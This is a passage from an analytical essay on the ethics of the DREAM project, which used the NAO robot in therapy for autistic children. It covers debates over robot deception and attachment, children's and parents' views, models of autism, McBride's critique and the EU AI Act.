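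3. *It pretends to be something it is not.* This assumes a sharp line between reality and appearance. Coeckelbergh draws on phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things appear in experience, to argue that a robot can appear as a machine in a laboratory and as a companion at home, and that neither appearance obviously has priority.

Coeckelbergh suggests judging a robot's emotional responses by whether they are appropriate to the situation rather than whether they are authentic. He also thinks that philosophers who tell contented users that their experience is an illusion risk being paternalistic. His practical advice is more cautious, since he says designers who want people to trust their robots should, for now, build ones that do not provoke the accusation of deception.

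His answer to the second claim works well for DREAM's exercises. When NAO acts out sadness for a child to copy, it demonstrates an expression, much as a drawing on a card would, and nobody considers such a drawing deceptive. His answer to the third claim is less convincing in a clinic. The girl who thinks NAO is lonely doesn't know, as the therapist does, that it will be switched off in a cupboard all weekend, and her mistake may upset her. Recognising this doesn't require a theory about reality and appearance.

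Sharkey and Sharkey hold that people naturally attribute life to things that move and respond, and that a robot strengthens this tendency because it keeps acting when nobody is controlling it. A child playing with a teddy bear supplies its half of the conversation and knows that she is pretending, but she may not know this with a robot. In their 2020 paper, they add that people can be deceived even when nobody has bad intentions. For example, some people with dementia believe that a therapy doll is a real baby, although its makers designed it as a toy. They argue that deception is wrong when it causes harm, and they fear that children who spend too much time with robots will miss out on the give and take of human relationships or come to prefer a companion that always agrees with them.

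The Sharkeys concede that the evidence of harm is indirect, because no ethics committee would let researchers raise children with robots as an experiment. They rely on cases of extreme deprivation, such as Romanian orphanages and Harry Harlow's experiments with monkeys reared by artificial mothers. Those cases differ greatly from a weekly session with a therapist in the room. The Sharkeys mainly criticise prolonged childcare by robots, and in the 2010 paper they say they have no ethical objection to therapeutic uses.

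Coeckelbergh and the Sharkeys are closer on autism therapy than the titles of their papers suggest. Coeckelbergh grants that it can be relevant to tell someone who has started to reject human contact that a robot is only a machine, and the Sharkeys grant that some illusions are harmless. They still disagree about how much a young child can take part knowingly. Coeckelbergh later compared such illusions to a magic show that performer and audience create together. The Sharkeys reply that this comparison suits an audience that knows it is watching a trick, but that very young children may not know this. DREAM's first clinical phase involved children aged three to five, so the Sharkeys' reply has some force there.

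Constantinescu, Uszkai and colleagues (2022), in *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development*, take a middle position. They follow Aristotle in reserving true friendship for people who wish each other well because of their good character, which rules robots out. But they see children's friendships as partly a form of exploratory play, in which a robot can serve much as an imaginary companion does. They attach conditions, including that the robot should not return affection as if it were a true friend, which would be a sensible rule for therapy robots in any case. Many autistic children find pretend play difficult, and DREAM's own imitation exercises trained it, so the comparison with imaginary companions is weaker for them.

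### Why DREAM used a human-shaped robot

The white book describes respondents' worries about friendship and attachment as a "challenge" to roboticists who develop human-looking robots for autism therapy. This challenge applied to DREAM itself, whose clinical work used NAO, a robot with the least accepted of the four shapes.

The project team considers NAO suitable because it behaves socially but keeps the qualities of an object, which is also why the team favours therapy robots in general. There was presumably a practical reason too, since a robot needs arms to point at a toy or show a child how to drink from a cup, and many animal-shaped robots could not do this. The survey probably did not influence the choice, because NAO's manufacturer was one of the project's partners.

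The mismatch may also be smaller than it looks. "Robots that look like humans" could describe NAO or the androids of the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, who built copies of himself and his daughter. Respondents who pictured an android may not have objected to NAO, a plastic figure with glowing eyes. Coeckelbergh and his colleagues warn against robots that look *too much* like humans, which is a narrower claim than the survey item. Asking respondents to rate photographs of particular robots would have resolved the ambiguity.

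### What autistic children prefer

Adults' views on what is acceptable reveal little about what children like. For *Gender and diagnostic differences in children's preferences for social robot design*, Benedicto Rodríguez, Zorrilla-Muñoz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 autistic children aged 3 to 14 and 22 neurotypical children aged 6 to 15 online, with a parent present. The children chose a favourite from six robots. The autistic children most often chose the human-shaped Pepper, which finished more than 20 percentage points ahead of NAO and the ball-shaped Leka. Pepper and NAO were the favourites across both groups. Nearly all the children wanted a robot with a soft voice and moving eyes. The autistic children mostly wanted a robot for play and company, while the neurotypical children were more interested in help with homework and sport.

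Autistic children seem to like human-shaped robots most, although adults accept that shape least, but the evidence is thin. Three of the six robots (Pepper, NAO and QTrobot) are human-shaped, so children choosing at random would pick such a robot half the time. Familiarity may matter too, since 84% of the autistic boys said that a robot they had already seen was shaped like a person. That figure describes past experience, not preference. The study provides little evidence about girls. It reports 18 autistic boys and 3 autistic girls, but some of its percentages fit 19 and 2.

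Benedicto Rodríguez and colleagues also interviewed 11 adults, and the experts among them mentioned the danger of emotional dependence. One was uneasy about a child treating a robot as a friend, but then recalled a girl who already talked to a fictional crocodile.

Pinto-Bernal, Sierra M. and colleagues (2023), in *Do different robot appearances change emotion recognition in children with ASD?*, varied the appearance of a single robot, which is a better way to isolate the effect of appearance. They worked in Colombia with CASTOR, a soft, low-cost robot that they developed with families and clinicians. Designers drew 50 sketches, 52 adults scored them, and 19 autistic children ranked the best nine. The children tended to prefer fantasy characters with childlike, exaggerated features, although imaginary creatures were only the third most popular choice among the adults in the 2016 survey.

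The team then made three outfits for CASTOR, one human-like, one fantastical and one robot-like, and randomly assigned seven autistic children to each. The children had to name and imitate happiness, sadness, anger and fear, first with a therapist and picture cards and then with the robot. Their scores did not differ significantly between outfits. With groups this small, and many children already near the maximum score, only a very large difference would have shown up, so the result does not establish that appearance doesn't affect learning.

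The robot-like outfit drew the most attention, with children looking at CASTOR for 72.56% of the session. Pinto-Bernal and colleagues recommend this outfit for future work, but the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance, and more attention to the robot is not clearly a benefit. The children looked at the therapist much less once the robot arrived. The team warns that a child who fixates on the robot may miss chances to engage with people, so a therapist choosing an outfit would also need to know how easily the child looks away from the robot.

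## Whose views count in the ethics of therapy robots

Adults in the 2016 survey accepted human-shaped robots least, but the autistic children in a later study liked one of them most. Neither result shows whether a therapist should use such a robot with a child. People *accept* a practice if they agree to it or go along with it, but a practice is *acceptable* if there are good reasons for allowing it. Some early ABA therapists punished autistic children with electric shocks, which was wrong even though some parents and colleagues accepted it. Conversely, a parent may refuse a harmless robot because of a film.

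In the survey, 85% of respondents agreed that "it is ethically acceptable" to use robots in autism therapy. This wording makes it easy to confuse how many people make that moral judgement with whether it is correct. Concluding from their agreement that the therapy is acceptable requires assuming either that the respondents are in a good position to judge or that their agreement itself gives permission. Most of them had no direct involvement with autistic children, so neither assumption fits them well. Parents are better placed because they know their child and can consent for that child. Autistic adults who had therapy when they were young also know what it is like to receive it.

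### Two reasons to ask

In the first note to their survey, Coeckelbergh and his co-authors defend asking lay people for their opinions. Their practical argument is that people will not use a robot that makes them uneasy. This assumes that researchers already know the truth about the robot, so opinions matter only as obstacles to its use, which a company could remove with better advertising. The argument also gives the most weight to people who can refuse the robot. A clinic can decline to buy one and a parent can cancel a session, but a four-year-old can do neither. The example in the note is the patient's feeling of comfort, which would be a reason to ask the child, but the questionnaire was aimed at parents and therapists.

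Coeckelbergh and his colleagues prefer the philosophical argument that scientific views should not necessarily have "epistemic, moral, and political priority". The argument works better for some of these kinds of priority than for others.

Epistemic priority concerns who is likely to be right about the facts. A controlled comparison is better evidence than a parent's impression of whether a child's new skills carry over to the playground. But a mother is probably a more reliable judge of whether her own child is upset than software that recognises 64% of facial expressions. Psychologists have no more moral priority in deciding how much discomfort a social skill is worth than engineers have in deciding which risks are worth taking. A clinical team should not have the political authority to make that trade-off for other people's children either. The argument therefore succeeds on morals and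 politics, and on some questions of fact, without the authors' more ambitious doubts about the line between objective and subjective knowledge.

It also leaves open how much weight each view should have. A questionnaire counts a parent's answer the same as a stranger's. The authors assume that all stakeholders should have a say. They acknowledge in another note that this raises larger questions about democracy, but set those aside.

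### Ethics inside the project

In addition to the DREAM project's survey, its ethics team used collaborative ethics, a method that Stahl and Coeckelbergh (2016) had developed for healthcare research in *Ethics of healthcare robotics*. The method belongs to "responsible research and innovation", the idea that researchers should deal with a technology's social effects while they are still designing it. The ethicist forms partnerships with engineers, clinicians and the people affected, and pays attention to differences in power among them. In the white book, the team contrasts this with a "top-down" model in which an expert works out the right answer alone.

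Engineers wanted something more concrete from this partnership. In the preliminary white book, the DREAM project's ethics team printed one complaint that papers on ethics "mostly only come with questions" and seldom explain how to improve the technology. The team accepted the criticism and promised to help build ethical constraints into the robot's control software. It also defended its continued conceptual work, arguing that someone had to question what the project assumed about autism.

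The final white book mainly presents the views of the ethics team. It lists eleven other researchers from the project as contributors, and some commented on drafts, but the team states that the text is not a consensus of the consortium. This left the ethicists free to criticise their own project, but it also meant that the engineers and psychologists had not committed to anything in the book.

### What parents and the public added

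The DREAM project's ethics team interviewed twelve parents, four in Romania whose children were receiving robot therapy and eight in England. It also interviewed the deputy head of a specialist autism school, a practitioner of therapy with horses, four other professionals, and two autistic children. Team members watched the experiments in Cluj, met six autism academics, and regularly attended a social group in Leicester for adults with Asperger's syndrome, a diagnosis that is now part of ASD. They tried repeatedly to interview speech and language therapists but never managed to, because contact details were out of date, messages went unanswered, and the therapists they reached were too busy. The team counts this as a finding because parents described the same trouble getting help.

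The parents worried very little about robots. They saw robots as one more device alongside tablets and games consoles, and did not fear that a robot would become more important to the child than they were. Some wondered about the long-term effect of introducing a robot at an early age.

The parents disagreed much more about ABA. Some called the method "robotic" because it is repetitive. Many doubted that children could use what they learned in therapy anywhere else. One parent's example was "A chicken is only a chicken if it is this one", presumably about a child who had learned to name one picture and no other chicken. Another parent had asked for intensive therapy and described three years of it, at seven or eight hours a day with one week off at the seaside. The survey could not have detected this disagreement, because a parent who dislikes ABA but thinks a robot makes it no worse could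 agree with every statement about robots.

The interviews also give a reason to be careful with parents' acceptance of robots. All the parents had struggled to get services, many had waited years for a diagnosis, and the team reports that all were open to "ANY therapy". Their willingness to try a robot is a good reason for offering one in a trial, but people with few options will accept a lot, so it may reflect the shortage of therapy more than their view of robots.

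In February 2017 the team held a mini-public, a small meeting in which ordinary people hear from experts and then deliberate. The team planned for ten participants and invited parents, therapists, a member of parliament and business leaders, among others. A parent of autistic children, members of the public, students and academics attended. They heard four short presentations and discussed how robots should change healthcare and autism services, while the facilitator only took notes.

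This group was more worried than the parents. Participants feared that people would become dependent on robots as they do on phones, that unscrupulous people would get hold of children's data, and that robots would add to a general rise in isolation. They objected to hidden operators and asked who had decided that healthcare should use robots, since the public seemed to have had almost no say.

Few survey respondents had worried about privacy. It came up at the meeting, but the organisers had put it on the list of topics. Dependency and the question of who decides were not on the list. The meeting was too small to show how common any of these worries are, but it does show which objections people raise when they have time to think beyond the therapy session itself. Both groups could be right, because the parents were judging a therapy for their own child, while the participants were judging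 a direction for the health service.

### What two children told the team

The white book includes transcripts of both interviews with children. A six-year-old in Romania, speaking through a translator, described NAO as a small robot, a machine and a pet, and agreed that it was a friend. When asked whether playing with NAO or Anna was better, the child chose Anna, saying, "I like most with the therapist."

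An eight-year-old in England, who was not receiving robot therapy, picked NAO as the most interesting robot in a set of pictures. He did not think robots could really be friends, because they have no emotions, and cartoons had made him suspect that artificial intelligence was dangerous. When the interviewer asked whether he would like to "meet" a robot, he asked why she was acting as if it were a person.

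Two children are far too few to generalise from, but the first interview suggests caution about the survey's item on friendship. Many adults would not accept a child seeing the robot as a friend, but this child did and still preferred the human. Neither interview included a question about the therapy itself, such as whether the child wanted it, what they disliked about it, or what they did when they wanted it to stop.

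### The dispute over models of autism

DREAM's work plan relied on a theory by the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, who distinguishes empathising (understanding and responding to other people's feelings) from systemising (the drive to understand and build systems that follow rules). In his theory, autistic people are weak at empathising and drawn to systemising. The project inferred from this that autistic children prefer robots to humans and would therefore learn faster with a robot.

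The ethics team changed its position during the project. The DREAM project's preliminary white book (2016) states as fact that autistic people tend to prefer things to persons. In the final version, the same sentence begins with "Some specialists in autism have argued".

Fieldwork seems to have contributed to the change. In Cluj, the children tried to keep their parents close during the experiments, and at a workshop in Britain they chose their caregivers over any game. Adults in the Leicester group signed up for sessions on how to behave at a party or what makes someone likeable. Several of the younger ones said they had wanted friends at school and that classmates had bullied or excluded them. The DREAM project's team suggests that rejection may explain some of the apparent preference for machines.

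Richardson, Coeckelbergh and colleagues (2018) argue in *Robot Enhanced Therapy for Children with Autism (DREAM)* that autistic children are differently social rather than unsocial. They also argue that roboticists have an interest in overstating how much these children like machines. If a school believes that a child prefers robots, it may stop investing in the child's relationships with people. They object, too, to comparisons between robots and autistic people, such as a computer scientist's remark that "almost all robots are autistic".

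These observations are strong evidence against the claim that autistic children generally prefer objects to people. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that the therapy depends on, that a child attends better to a robot than to a human partner during an exercise. A boy can love his mother, find a stranger's face exhausting and find NAO easy. In DREAM's first clinical phase, the children showed more interest in the robot than in the human partner. The project could have dropped Baron-Cohen's theory and kept the robot, provided that it tested the narrower claim.

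As an alternative, the ethics team turned to the social model of disability, which locates disability largely in how society treats people. The team adopted a moderate version of the model. It insisted that autistic people have real difficulties with a partly biological basis, and did not treat all disability as a social construct, as the extreme version does. If a girl has no friends because her classmates bully her, training her to take turns does not address the main cause. Richardson and colleagues therefore recommend more awareness of autism in schools and workplaces, whereas DREAM's exercises tried to change only the child.

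Five of the 2018 article's eight authors came from the project's technical side, including the roboticists Tony Belpaeme and Bram Vanderborght, so the ethicists had persuaded some colleagues to put their names to a critique of the project's starting point. None of the psychologists who led the clinical work was an author.

### McBride's critique

A much harsher response to the 2018 article came from the ethics team's own university. McBride (2020), in *Robot Enhanced Therapy for Autistic Children*, argues that DREAM's ethics focused on the technology and the institutions around it and overlooked the child. He applies a framework he calls ACTIVE ethics (autonomy, community, transparency, identity, value and empathy). Under autonomy, for example, he asks who is in control, and concludes that a robot that instructs an autistic child takes control from someone who already has too little. He would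 have the child tell the robot what to do instead.

Some of his description of DREAM is wrong. He writes as if the project isolated children in a room with a robot in charge, but a therapist stayed with them and could overrule the robot. He also refers to forty hours a week of rote learning, but children in the first clinical phase had eight sessions with the robot after the initial ones. His more specific charges deserve separate answers.

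In the survey, 85% of respondents accepted the use of robots in healthcare generally, and the same share accepted it in therapy for autistic children. McBride quotes the statement about healthcare, objects that it is vague, and says that the question should have been "not whether but why". The charge of vagueness mostly fails, because the statement about therapy is much more specific. McBride's second criticism is fair, since the questionnaire did not ask people for their reasons.

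**The project almost entirely left out autistic children's views.** McBride notes that it held two interviews, compared with more than twenty workshops and meetings on robot ethics. The team had also observed children in the experiments, and some of the researchers behind the survey had earlier asked autistic children which robots they liked. But a child can like a robot's appearance without wanting the therapy, so McBride's criticism still holds. A young child may be unable to discuss ethics, but can turn away, leave the table or ask to stop. The team could have recorded how often children did so and how the adults responded. It could also have asked the adults in Leicester what they thought of therapy robots, but the white book doesn't report that it did. The later survey that compared a robot with a tablet did include autistic adults.

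In its white book, the DREAM project's team examines ABA, tracing the method to the behaviourists John Watson and B. F. Skinner, noting that it can take up forty hours a week, and reporting parents' doubts. McBride's claim that nobody examined ABA was a response to the 2018 article, which gives the method much less space. Still, the team reaches no verdict on ABA in the white book, and it leaves out the early use of punishment and the views of autistic people.

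That omission matters because the robot was meant to deliver ABA, and if a therapy harms children, supervising the robot well will not prevent the harm. McBride cites a 2018 study that linked ABA to symptoms of post-traumatic stress. By his account, about half of the women and girls who had been through ABA had these symptoms. The study was an online survey, so people with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer, and it provides little evidence about the effects of a few short sessions of games with a robot. It is still a good reason to investigate harm, which DREAM's exercise scores could not measure.

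McBride also rejects a purely social model because he thinks autism involves real differences in the brain that call for therapy. His position here is closer to the ethics team's than his tone suggests. His own picture of "the autistic child" as overwhelmed by emotion and eager for company comes from published accounts. It generalises about a group in which no two children are alike, as the parents repeatedly told the team.

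### From the white book to EU law

The DREAM project's ethics team closes the white book with three modest findings. Parents are well-informed and important stakeholders. Nobody had encouraged the roboticists to learn about more than one model of autism, and they should respect the children's complex emotional and social lives. Many other concerns about robots in healthcare still need discussion. Elsewhere, the team advises the project to choose its language about autism carefully, to value children's attachments to their families, and to stop treating one type of robot as suitable for every child. These findings and recommendations don't cover when a clinic should end a course of robot therapy or what it should do if a child objects.

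The team also leaves open whether the robot is a tool of ABA or something more. The question was prompted by the European Parliament's draft report on "electronic persons", which Richardson discussed with its lead author, Mady Delvaux. The draft proposed registering "smart" robots, which, among other criteria, have sensors, learn from experience, have a physical form and adapt to their environment. DREAM's system would have met most of these criteria. The team saw no immediate effect on the project and took no position on the proposal.

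The EU has since taken a different approach in its Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, which creates no electronic persons and places duties on the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so it applies less to a project like DREAM than to a company that wanted to sell the resulting system.

Such a company would probably market the robot as a treatment, which could make it a medical device. The Act treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment before sale, and then requires risk management, documentation and human oversight. Software that infers emotions from faces, as DREAM's did, is also high-risk in most settings. Since February 2025, the Act has banned such software in schools and workplaces except for medical or safety reasons, so a therapy robot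 that used it in a classroom would depend on that exception. Under the 2024 text, the high-risk rules were to apply to emotion recognition from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing both dates.

The Act also prohibits AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age or disability, if it materially distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. ABA aims to change the behaviour of disabled children, so a critic who considers it harmful might think the prohibition describes the therapy. But according to the law's preamble, the prohibition should not affect lawful medical treatment, including psychological treatment, that follows medical standards such as explicit consent from the patient or the patient's legal representatives, who for a four-year-old are normally the parents.
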